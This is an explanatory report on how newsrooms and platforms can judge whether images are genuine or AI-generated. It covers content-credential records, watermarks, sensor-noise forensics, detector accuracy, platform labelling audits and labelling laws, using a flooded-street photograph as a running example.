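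The contestants could check their results against the leaderboard five times a day, an advantage that a forger may lack. A public watermark checker gives forgers similar feedback. Young and colleagues therefore advise companies to take extra precautions, such as using several watermarks or separate keys, before they open a checker to everyone. Yet California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to offer a public tool for detecting their generated content. It also requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, but Young and colleagues say sophisticated attackers can remove even the best marks.

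### When the signed record contradicts the watermark

Validators and watermark decoders normally don't use each other's results. Nemecek and colleagues showed that a picture can therefore pass both checks even though the results conflict.

They generated 500 pictures and hid a 256-bit watermark from Meta's collection in each, as an AI company might. They then signed every picture twice. One manifest correctly declared that AI had made the picture, while the other described a human edit and didn't mention AI. The team says they didn't have to break any cryptography, because C2PA's specification doesn't require signers to declare that a picture is AI-generated.

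C2PA's Verify site showed the picture as AI-generated when it carried the first manifest and as edited by a person when it carried the second. The only warning was that the researchers' home-made certificate came from an unrecognised issuer. A misleading manifest with a trusted certificate would not have triggered that warning.

The team also compressed, cropped and rescaled the pictures before signing them. At least 90% of the bits in every mark survived, above the 75% threshold, so ordinary handling would not have removed the contradiction.

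Nemecek and colleagues propose that software run both checks and compare the answers.

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Their name for the result | Flood pictures that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone | A or B without a record or a mark |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | B after someone deletes its manifest |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content | A, but also B if someone removes its mark and signs it |
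| Yes, declares AI | Yes | Verified synthetic | B with an honest record |
| Yes, doesn't mention AI | Yes | Authenticated fake | B with a misleading record, but also A with a forged mark |

This comparison classified all 3,500 test files correctly, but the team made every file itself and knew which watermark to look for, which makes the result less impressive. The team also didn't test any pictures with a valid manifest and no watermark, as a genuine signed photograph would normally have, so the results don't measure how often the software would wrongly flag A.

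A genuine photograph has no AI watermark, so nobody would notice that a forger had removed one, although Nemecek and colleagues argue that the removal leaves a noticeable gap. The term "authenticated fake" is also accurate only if the watermark is right and the manifest is wrong. If someone has forged a watermark on A, the reverse is true, so software should report a conflict and leave the verdict to an investigator.

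Even so, the comparison seems worth making, since it needs only two checks that already exist. It might even catch picture D, the photograph of a screen showing B, because D would have both a valid camera signature and an AI watermark if B's watermark survived being photographed. This is still untested, since the team's test imitated a screenshot rather than a photograph of a screen.

The team also suggests that C2PA require editing programs to check for an AI watermark before signing an image. This would help an honest editor who doesn't know where a picture came from. But every program would then need decoders for the common watermarks, which would give forgers many more ways to test their work.

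### Which combinations deserve confidence

Young and colleagues went through the possible combinations more systematically and included fingerprints as a third signal. They assumed that a company generates and signs a picture on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, and stores the manifest and a fingerprint. Each of the three checks can succeed, fail or give a conflicting answer, for instance when a watermark leads to a manifest whose hash doesn't match the file.

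They counted 60 combinations, of which only 20 justify high confidence. All 20 amount to one of two situations:

1. The file contains a valid manifest, and its hash matches the file.
2. The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

Both depend on an exact hash, because a watermark alone can't show that nobody has changed the picture. The second situation is probably rare on social media, where platforms usually recompress pictures, so the hash stops matching. The watermark can still point to the right record, but the result counts as low confidence. A fingerprint match counts only as a lead, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

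Microsoft's procedure would miss the contradiction that Nemecek and colleagues found, because it stops once it has a valid manifest with a matching hash and doesn't look for a watermark. That is reasonable for pictures from Microsoft's own generators, where the company controls both the picture and the record, but much riskier for a manifest from an unknown editing program or a phone. Young and colleagues themselves warn that manifests from insecure devices can contain false statements, so for these it would be safer to check for a watermark as well.

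The two teams also want to show the public different things. Nemecek and colleagues want interfaces that tell users about conflicts. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because viewers might read too much into weaker signals, and leave those to investigators. For a trivial AI edit to photograph A, they suggest showing a small version of the original and highlighting the area that changed. Viewers could then see that the flood was there before the edit. If the tool reported only an AI watermark, many would conclude that the flood was fake.

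However, hiding all uncertain results would also hide conflicts that picture editors need to know about. If a picture has a valid manifest and a watermark that contradicts it, the editor needs to know about both, even if nobody can yet say which is wrong. Telling the editor that the two disagree, without calling the picture a fake, would be more useful than showing nothing.

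## Judging an image from its content

Many pictures reach a newspaper without a signed record or a watermark. The picture desk then has to judge the pixels and the scene, which requires no cooperation from whoever made the picture.

### The noise pattern of a sensor

Because of small manufacturing flaws, the cells of an image sensor respond to light slightly differently. One cell may always read 1% too high and its neighbour half a percent too low. This pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), stays the same from picture to picture and differs between sensors, even in cameras of the same model. In *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) used this pattern to work out which camera had taken a picture, and tested the method on about 320 pictures from nine cameras.

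The analyst needs either the camera or a set of pictures that are known to come from it. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, describe the usual procedure. Software smooths the noise out of each photograph *I* to get a clean version *D*, and keeps the difference, *R* = *I* − *D*. The estimated pattern at each pixel is then

*K* = Σ(*R* × *D*) / Σ(*D*²),

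where the sums run over all the photographs. Suppose a pixel reads 101 and 202 in two photographs, and the clean versions have 100 and 200. The formula gives (1 × 100 + 2 × 200) / (100² + 200²) = 0.01, so this cell reads 1% too high. In practice *R* also contains random noise and remnants of the scene, but these change from picture to picture and mostly average out.

To test a questioned picture, the software extracts the picture's noise and measures how closely that noise matches the pattern expected from the camera, *I* × *K*. It repeats the measurement with the pattern shifted to many wrong positions, which shows how much agreement arises by chance. The score is the squared agreement in the right position divided by the average squared agreement in the wrong ones. Analysts have commonly treated a score above 60 as a match.

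This worked very well on older cameras. *Rethinking Image Sensor Noise for Forensic Advantage* (2018) cites a test that accepted only 0.0024% of wrong cameras and rejected 2.4% of right ones. A match is strong evidence that a particular sensor recorded the picture, but picture D, the photograph of a screen, would also match its camera. The pug picture that Nikon's Z6III signed would probably not have matched, because no sensor recorded any of it.

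The method can also locate an edit. In *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan compared pictures with the camera's pattern region by region and looked for areas where the pattern was missing. In picture C, it could be missing from the patch of street where the AI tool removed a person.

Phones have made all of this harder. Iuliani and colleagues reported high false-alarm rates on recent devices in *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020). Heavy processing on these devices can add patterns that several phones share. Loison and colleagues tested 30 phones from the Pixel 10 Pro, Galaxy S25 Ultra and iPhone 17 Pro Max families. To limit false matches between phones with the same model and software to 5%, they had to raise the threshold from 60 to between 213 and 2,652. On iPhones running iOS 26.1, the test then matched only 11.2% of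 pictures to the phone that had taken them.

The researchers improved this by subtracting the average score that the picture gets with other phones of the same kind. The recognition rate rose to 93.8% on those iPhones, but only from 30% to 44% in one group of Samsung phones. The researchers consider the method unready for real cases. They had at most six phones in each group, and a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for forensic work. Their test also made a wrong phone easier to rule out than it would be for investigators who had seized one, because the right phone was always among those used for comparison and its high score lowered the wrong phone's result.

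A camera's noise pattern isn't secret either. In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen consider a forger who estimates the pattern from someone's pictures and copies it onto a picture from another camera to frame that person. They developed ways to reveal the copying, but these help only if the analyst thinks to use them. The lack of secrecy also puts anonymous photographers at risk, because a stranger may be able to link their pictures by the noise even after they have deleted every name and serial number.

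### Shadows, reflections and perspective

An investigator can test whether the scene obeys the rules of optics. If the sun is the only light, straight lines drawn from the tip of each shadow through the top of the object that casts it should meet at one point, which may be far outside the frame. That point is the sun's position in the picture or, if the sun is behind the camera, the point opposite it. The kerbs and window ledges of a straight street should run towards a common vanishing point. A street lamp is directly above its reflection in still water, so the lines joining several lamps to their reflections should be parallel in the picture if the camera was level.

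These checks rely on the positions of large objects, so compression and resizing barely affect them. They even work on photographs of screens, because a camera with a good lens keeps the straight lines on a flat screen straight. An error in B's perspective will therefore still be there in D. But checking shadows and reflections requires a suitable scene, and floods tend to come with overcast skies and choppy water. C would pass unless the tool had left the missing person's shadow or reflection behind. Images from a generator that has learned perspective well would pass too.

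A fake image can look plausible, so facts about the event it shows can be better evidence than details such as lighting. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed several AI models a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. GPT-5.6-sol accepted it as real because the lighting and terrain were consistent with a real fire. Kimi-K3 rejected it, partly because the letters and flames were irregular and partly because it had information that the sign survived the wildfire.

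### Traces of the generator

Many generators build a small version of the picture and then enlarge it, which can leave a faint regular grid. A Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of different widths and directions, shows this grid as a few unusually strong waves. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports that early detectors looked for these patterns in the output of GANs, the leading type of generator before diffusion models.

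Another approach is to run the picture through a diffusion model and measure how closely the model reproduces it. The model tends to reproduce generated pictures more closely than photographs. DIRE, the detector that flagged up to 98.1% of genuine smartphone photographs as generated in one test, works this way.

Most current detectors are trained classifiers. Developers give a neural network labelled photographs and generated pictures, and training adjusts the network until its scores separate the two. The developers may let the network find its own clues or direct it towards known ones. MAFDNet, the detector presented in *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is directed towards known clues. Its fixed filters bring out fine texture, differences between a pixel and its neighbours, detail that disappears when the picture is shrunk and enlarged again, and differences between the colour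 channels. A separate part of the network examines the Fourier transform. Leaving out any one group of filters reduced accuracy by five to seven percentage points.

Detectors can also learn clues that have nothing to do with generation. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) cites research showing that in common datasets the photographs and the generated pictures differ in JPEG compression and size, and that detectors learn these differences. Such a detector can score well on its own dataset but fail when someone saves a generated picture as a JPEG. Developers can avoid this by processing both kinds of picture the same way, as Ding and colleagues did.

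### New generators and old detectors

The larger problem is that a new generator may not leave the traces a detector has learned. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) showed this by testing detectors on material that people had shared or submitted for checking in 2024, including 1,975 images. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The AUC of open-source image detectors was 45% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than forensic analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

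Those fakes are now old. A test by Ding and colleagues, from November 2026, contains 126,600 pictures from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, and an equal number of photographs. They tried 15 detectors as released, and most classified about half the images correctly. They then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

| Detector | Fakes caught, as released | Photographs wrongly flagged, as released | Fakes caught, retrained | Photographs wrongly flagged, retrained |
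|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.2% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 40.5% |
| AIDE | 0.1% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 13.9% |
| LTD | 3.7% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 23.6% |
| UnivFD | 50.9% | 45.2% | 79.2% | 22.1% |
| MAFDNet | New detector | New detector | 87.3% | 10.3% |

SAFE wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the photographs, but it also missed almost every fake. Retraining clearly helps, and it took only about 250 pictures from most of the generators. But the retrained detectors were tested on the same 26 generators. On a collection that included images from unfamiliar generators, MAFDNet caught 65.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 25.7% of the photographs.

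The results of the NTIRE 2026 contest look much better. Gushchin and colleagues gave the teams training pictures from 20 generators and held back most of the best generators for the tests. They also distorted half of the test pictures with up to five changes in a row, such as compression and blur. The winning team reached an average AUC of 0.997 on clean pictures and 0.972 on distorted ones. It combined several large vision models and trained them on millions of pictures, many of them deliberately damaged. Another team scored 0.995 on clean pictures but only 0.834 on distorted ones.

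AUC measures how well a detector ranks pictures, so a newspaper can't use it to work out how many photographs the detector would wrongly flag at a particular threshold. The contest also used only pictures generated from text, which the organisers had matched to photographs in subject, size and compression. Fakes that people share to deceive others vary more in these respects.

Yu and colleagues, two of whom were on the winning team, collected 600 AI-generated or edited pictures that had circulated online, many of them with false claims about public events. Reviewers confirmed each one through a creator's admission, an original photograph, a visible mark or a published investigation. For comparison, the team added 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors on the pictures, but not the one that won the contest.

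The ten conventional detectors caught an average of 27.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. Six AI models specialised in forensics caught 38.7% and wrongly flagged 17.8%. Eight general-purpose models, of the kind behind chatbots, did best, catching 51.9% and wrongly flagging 5.6%. One conventional detector, PE-518, had averaged 95% accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks but scored 60.6% in this test, where guessing would give 50%.

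General-purpose models' lead comes only partly from analysing the pixels. In 126 cases, the researchers had both the original post and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping helped most conventional detectors, but GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate fell from 61.9% to 34.1% because it had been using captions and visible watermarks. A journalist would sensibly use these clues too, but a watermark doesn't help if a forger crops it out. The models' training data may also have included some of these fakes and articles debunking them. However, the researchers limited the models' reasoning and gave them only the picture, so a reporter who also lets a model search the web might get better results.

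### Small edits and ordinary damage

Picture C is harder to catch than B because most of it is still a photograph. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detectors on photographs in which recent AI tools had removed or replaced objects. With photographs and edited pictures given equal weight, the detectors averaged between 50% and 71% accuracy. Training one detector on pictures from a newer generator raised its accuracy on wholly generated images from 56% to 93%, but left it at about 61% on edits.

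The collection by Yu and colleagues includes a real case much like C. According to a Chinese newspaper, someone submitted a photograph of a shopfront as proof that a fire hazard was gone. AI had removed two parked vehicles from it. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edit. In 17 of the researchers' 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both versions.

Whether an analyst can locate an edit depends heavily on how the tool made it. Some tools paste the new patch into the original photograph, so the noise and compression inside the patch differ from those around it. Others regenerate the whole picture, including the parts that look unchanged. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on both kinds of edit, scoring them from 0 for missing the edited area completely to 1 for marking it exactly. CAT-Net, the best program for pasted edits,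 scored 0.89 on those and 0.02 on regenerated pictures. Training another program on regenerated pictures raised its score on them from 0.13 to 0.74. But programs trained on edits from only one generator did badly on edits from others.

Detectors of wholly generated images can often recognise a regenerated picture as synthetic, although they can't locate the change. Their results can mislead the reader even when they are right about the pixels. If someone runs genuine photograph A through an AI enhancer, every pixel may change, but the picture still correctly shows that Mill Street was flooded. Mareen and colleagues cite research in which enhanced genuine photographs set off detectors. They also found that AI enhancement weakens the traces in edited pictures, so it can cause both false alarms and missed edits.

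Ordinary compression also makes detectors less accurate, though how much depends on the detector. When Jiang and colleagues saved their test pictures as JPEGs at quality 50, a fairly strong compression setting, their own detector's accuracy on generated images fell from 96% to 89%, while another detector's fell from 84% to 57%. At quality 75, their detector lost less than a percentage point. A picture that has passed through several messaging services has usually been compressed and resized more than once, so a newspaper should test the earliest copy it can find.

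### When most alarms are false

Even a detector far better than these would flag more real photographs than fakes when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were fake, a detector that caught 95% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs would flag 95 fakes and 495 photographs, so only about 16% of the images it flagged would be fake.

Catching more fakes would hardly change this. Even if the detector found all 100, only 17% of its alarms would be correct, because most of them come from real photographs. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of correct alarms to 66%.

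The next table applies the same calculation to rates that Yu and colleagues measured. It covers a platform where 1% of images are fake and a picture desk that checks only doubtful images, half of which are fake.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right, 1% fake | Alarms that are right, half fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 28% | 97% |
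| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 16% | 95% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 10% | 92% |
| UniGenDet | 45.0% | 9.6% | 5% | 82% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 57% |

FakeVLM catches the largest share of fakes in the table, but its alarms are the least likely to be correct. The same detector can also be useful on a picture desk and a nuisance on a platform. The figures assume that the measured rates hold for other pictures. The lowest false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 638 photographs, and Gemini's 1.6% corresponds to ten of them.

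### Evasion, combination and retraining

The detectors in these tests mostly faced people who weren't specifically trying to fool them. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors against image processing methods that people had described publicly online. Depending on the detector, the most effective single method evaded detection in 25% to 100% of attempts. The test used only 105 generated images, but it suggests that a forger may not need special expertise to evade a detector. A low score is therefore weakest as evidence that a photograph is real when someone had a strong reason to obtain that score.

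Defenders can combine detectors that rely on different evidence. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes in Yu and colleagues' collection that all ten conventional detectors missed. However, flagging a picture whenever either of two detectors classifies it as fake also adds up their false alarms. Of the 188 pairs of detectors from different groups that the researchers tried, only 103 did better overall than the stronger type of detector alone. For 222 of the 600 fakes (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 detectors missed the forgery.

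Developers can also retrain a detector whenever a new generator appears. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) tries to do this with few pictures, at most 305 from each of 19 recent generators. *Fleet* (2026) also adapts detectors from a few examples. Both approaches are consistent with the large improvements that Ding and colleagues measured. But somebody first has to notice the new generator and obtain its pictures, which is difficult if a forger uses a private model. Retraining also has to account for new cameras, or the detector may learn to flag their photographs.

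### How well people do

People vary in accuracy as much as detectors do. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits and were right 85% of the time on average. They did better on computers than on phones. The generated portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and newer generators have since overtaken both.

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to judge 20 pictures at a time, and their average accuracy was only 54%. Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures made with Midjourney, and participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each picture.

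The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Two thirds of the portraits in the larger study's pool were generated, so someone who called every picture AI would have scored about 67% if each person saw a similar mix. The real portraits also all came from one collection, whose style people may have learned to recognise. Pavão's 54% comes from hard cases, not from the full range of pictures people see online. But a forger can choose as carefully as Pavão did and publish only the most convincing of a hundred attempts.

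Training may help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) gave analysts untimed tests before and after a course. One group saw image set A first and then set B, while the other saw them in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets couldn't explain the improvement. But a course built around the mistakes of current generators will go out of date, just as a detector does.

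People's confidence in their ability to spot AI content is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which deals with synthetic legal evidence, cites a study of social media users that found a pronounced gap between the two. It also cites a large study across several countries in which participants often did no better than chance.

### Sorting pictures and settling disputes

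Detectors are most useful for deciding what to examine first. Suppose a picture desk has 1,000 doubtful pictures, half of them fake, and a detector with Gemini's measured rates. It would flag about 308, of which only eight would be real photographs, so journalists could sensibly start there. They couldn't publish the other 692 unchecked, because 200 of them (29%) would be fake.

A detector can also show an expert which parts of a picture to examine. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes programs that mark the suspicious region of a picture or show which areas influenced its score. If a program marks a patch of pavement in picture C, the expert can examine the noise there, look for a leftover shadow and search for other photographs of the same doorway. Once investigators have the phone that supposedly took the picture, it is also worth comparing the phone's sensor noise with the picture's.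 The expert can then explain the findings in a way that another expert can check.

A detector's score alone gives a reader no evidence to check. The chance that a picture with a score of 0.95 is fake also depends on how common fakes are among similar pictures and how often the detector errs on pictures of that kind, so the score shouldn't be read as a 95% probability. There may be no measured error rate for photographs from the newest phone or fakes from an unknown generator. If one detector gives a photograph of a flood a score of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, a court needs evidence that depends on neither detector, rather than an average of the two scores. That evidence could be the original file, the phone, or someone else's photograph of the same flood.

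## Missing records, platform labels and what viewers conclude

Some of the pictures a newspaper has to judge from their pixels had a signed record when they left the camera. If someone takes a screenshot of photograph A, the phone writes a new file containing only what was on the screen, and the camera's manifest stays in the original file. C2PA warns users against taking screenshots and against re-exporting files through programs that drop metadata, but people do both every day without meaning to deceive anyone.

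Resizing a photograph can remove its manifest or make it invalid. Many programs copy the pixels into a new file and leave out any data they don't recognise, so the manifest disappears. Others copy the manifest along with the resized picture, but the hard binding no longer matches the file, so a validator reports the record as invalid rather than missing.

Social networks resize and recompress most uploads to save space, and they often delete metadata because it can contain things like a home address. People can also remove a record on purpose. A reader who receives a file with no record can't tell whether a network deleted the record, a person removed it, or the picture never had one.

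### What platforms keep and what they show

A social network that receives a signed file decides separately whether to keep the record in the copy that users see and whether to tell users what the record contained. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can also label picture B as AI-generated but delete the manifest that revealed this. Users then have to trust the platform, and the label is lost when someone downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere.

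Several audits have tested platform labels by uploading AI-generated material. In October 2025, The Washington Post put the same AI-generated video on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was synthetic, and viewers could easily miss the notice.

In a much larger audit that month, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own AI tools. Pinterest was the best at labelling images but missed 45% of them.

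Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, from March 2026, in which even the device used for the upload affected the result. Incompatible formats were part of the problem. Meta's AI tool marked its images as synthetic in ordinary photo metadata, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't check that part of the file.

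In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough audit so far. They used ten AI tools to make nine realistic images and eight realistic videos of a person walking down a street. On 21 September they uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the videos to YouTube as well. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Audit | Material | Platforms | Share labelled |
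|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One AI-generated video | 8 | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files | 4 | 61%, from 41% (X) to 82% (Instagram) |

The platforms seem to be improving, although the audits used different files and tools, and the September uploads all came from one account on one day. Many of the remaining failures look avoidable. All four platforms labelled everything made with Google's Gemini. Instagram and X also labelled the files from OpenAI, which carried a C2PA record and a watermark, but TikTok and YouTube missed them.

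Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their own posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original metadata and C2PA records, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still identify their own companies' files. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files.

None of these audits tested a photograph signed by a camera. A platform that deletes B's record will probably delete A's too, and A has no AI company's watermark as a backup.

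Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts and closely examined 500 of them. They found 400 of these by searching for words such as "flood" and "war". Those 400 included 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic or manipulated content that viewers could mistake for the truth. Only 14 of these deepfakes carried a platform's label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

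The real number of deepfakes was probably higher, because the researchers counted only posts with clear visual signs. Another five posts carried a platform's AI label, though the researchers found no such signs in them.

### Who has to mark, keep and show

Until recently, AI companies and platforms mostly labelled content voluntarily. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of new generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July. Older systems have until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

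Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake to disclose visibly that it is artificial. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. Rijsbosch and colleagues expect this exemption to cover a large share of social media users.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* helps companies meet these duties. Under the code, AI companies should use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and may add a database of fingerprints. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology fits its description of the signed metadata.

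The companies also promise the public a free way to check for their marks. Today a fact-checker has to try each company's tool, so by 2 February 2027 the companies must provide a way to find the right tool. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the code by the end of July.

The code says AI systems should, where feasible, keep existing marks on pictures that users feed into them. It doesn't require the same of social networks, which fall under the Digital Services Act. That act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. It lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one possible measure, but doesn't require them.

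California has gone further with SB 942, passed in 2024, which covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users. AB 853, passed a year later, delayed that law's start and added duties for platforms and camera makers.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Machine-readable marks, since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detection tool, since 2 August 2026 |
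| Large platforms | Labels are one suggested way to reduce risks | Must detect standard records, show them to users and not knowingly strip them, from 1 January 2027 |
| Camera and phone makers | No duty under Article 50 to sign photographs | Must offer a record of the device and time, switched on by default, in models first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |

California's rule for platforms could matter most to the photographer of picture A, because it covers records from cameras as well as from AI tools. But it applies only as far as technically feasible. C2PA already lets a platform that recompresses a file sign a new manifest for the smaller version and include the camera's manifest in it, so the need to recompress would be a weak excuse for losing the camera's signature.

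The camera rule should make records much more common after 2028. It requires a record of the maker, the model and the time, but it doesn't guarantee that the record is hard to forge. For example, Nikon's Z6III attached a record to a fake picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

### Finding a lost record again

If a platform removes the manifest, software may still be able to find a copy. The photographer or camera maker first has to store the manifest in an online database and link it to the picture with a soft binding, which can be a watermark or a fingerprint. The recovery then has three steps:

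1. The reader's software reads an identification number from the watermark, or calculates a fingerprint from the pixels.
2. It sends the number or fingerprint to the database, which returns the stored manifest.
3. It checks the manifest's signature and compares its hash with the file.

The NSA and its partner agencies use the name "Durable Content Credentials" for records that have both a watermark and a fingerprint as backup.

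For a recompressed picture from social media, the hash won't match, so the reader learns only that someone signed a record for a picture that looked much like this one. That can still be very useful. For picture E, the genuine photograph with a false caption, the recovered record could show that it was taken on Mill Street, not in the town named in the caption. For picture C, the record could lead to a small version of A that still shows the missing person.

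Fingerprints can match the wrong picture. Suppose a database contains a billion fingerprints, and any two unrelated pictures have a one-in-a-million chance of matching. A single search would then return about 1,000 wrong matches. If a stricter comparison cut the chance to one in a trillion, only about one search in 1,000 would return a wrong match, but the software would also miss more cropped or filtered pictures. Two photographers standing side by side could also take pictures similar enough to match.

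A watermark is much less likely to match by accident. If it holds a 60-bit number, a random misreading has about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching one of a billion stored records. The main danger is that somebody deliberately copies a watermark from one picture to another, so the reader's software should always show the picture from the record next to the one being checked.

Companies, agencies and camera makers can each keep their own store of C2PA manifests. C2PA specifies how software can request a manifest but doesn't run a central database, so the reader's software has to find the right store. Whoever runs a store can't alter a manifest without breaking its signature, but they can lose it, withhold it or go out of business. They may also learn which pictures people are checking.

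C2PA's deployment guidance suggests that combining the methods could make records recoverable "no matter where content travels", but gives no measured recovery rate. The nearest evidence is Google's test, in which software could still read about 79% of TrustMark's watermarks after random changes to the pictures. That figure is closer to an upper limit for recovery by watermark, because a picture's manifest may be missing from the database or stored in one that the software doesn't search. If half of the readable watermarks led to a manifest, software would recover about 40% of the records.

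### What a missing record proves

Readers who find no record for a photograph may suspect that it is fake. How much suspicion is justified depends mainly on what share of genuine photographs reach readers with a record.

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 pictures, half of them fake, and that 2% of the genuine photographs and none of the fakes have a valid camera record. Then 10 pictures have a record and 990 don't. Of those 990, 500 (50.5%) are fake, so a missing record raises the chance that a picture is fake by only half a percentage point.

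If 95% of the genuine photographs had a record, only 25 would lack one. The images without records would then be 500 fakes and 25 genuine photographs, so an image without a record would have about a 95% chance of being fake.

| Genuine photographs that arrive with a record | Chance that a picture without one is fake, if half of all pictures are fake | The same chance, if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|
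| 2% | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 67% | 2% |
| 95% | 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% |

The last column shows why a platform shouldn't treat every unsigned picture as suspicious, even if almost all cameras signed their pictures. With 95% coverage and one fake in a hundred, five out of six pictures without a record would still be genuine.

How often records are stripped matters as much as how many cameras sign their photographs. If 95% of photographs had a record at capture but nine out of ten of those lost it before reaching viewers, only 9.5% would still have one. In the first example, a missing record would then raise the chance that a photograph is fake only from 50% to 52.5%.

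Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports on 31,734 checks made with an online tool from the Japanese company Uravation. Only 5.8% of the images had C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People choose which images to check, so these aren't typical pictures, and some of the 5.8% must have come from AI generators. The share of genuine photographs with a camera record may therefore be even lower.

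Honest AI companies attach records to the images their tools generate. If the share of fakes with an AI company's record is larger than the share of photographs with a camera's record, a missing record is slight evidence that a picture is a real photograph, just as a missing AI watermark is. A forger who deliberately removes the AI record would benefit from that reasoning.

C2PA advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". This advice is fine if it means checking the place, date and source, as a newspaper would anyway. But at present, a missing record is hardly a reason to suspect one picture more than another.

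A missing record means more when the newspaper knows the sender's habits. If an agency photographer has sent signed files for two years and one picture of the flood arrives without a record, the picture desk should ask why. It has no such reason to question a missing record from a passer-by with a five-year-old phone.

### What viewers conclude from a label

A record that survives can still mislead people who don't understand it. In 2023 Feng and colleagues tested how 595 people in the United States and Britain judged pictures and videos from social media when they could see provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive items, especially when it showed that someone had combined several pictures. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest items, because they confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture.

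Both parts of that result apply to the flooded street. If careless resizing invalidates A's record, some viewers may conclude that Mill Street never flooded. With E, viewers may make the opposite mistake and take its valid camera record as support for its false caption.

More recent research deals mostly with labels on AI content. According to the review in *Drowning in AI Slop*, several studies up to 2026 found that labels can help people recognise AI content and can counter misinformation, and that users generally want them. Other studies found that labelling can reduce belief in a true claim shown beside an AI picture and increase belief in misleading AI pictures that have no label. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that deepfake videos continued to influence people despite warnings.

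The effect on unlabelled pictures is a particular worry because platforms miss so many deepfakes. Among the 400 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with words like "flood", 43 were deepfakes, or about 11%. Removing the 14 labelled deepfakes leaves 29 among 386 posts, or 7.5%. A viewer who sees no label should therefore be only slightly less suspicious than before. Someone who assumes the platform has labelled every deepfake will be far too trusting.

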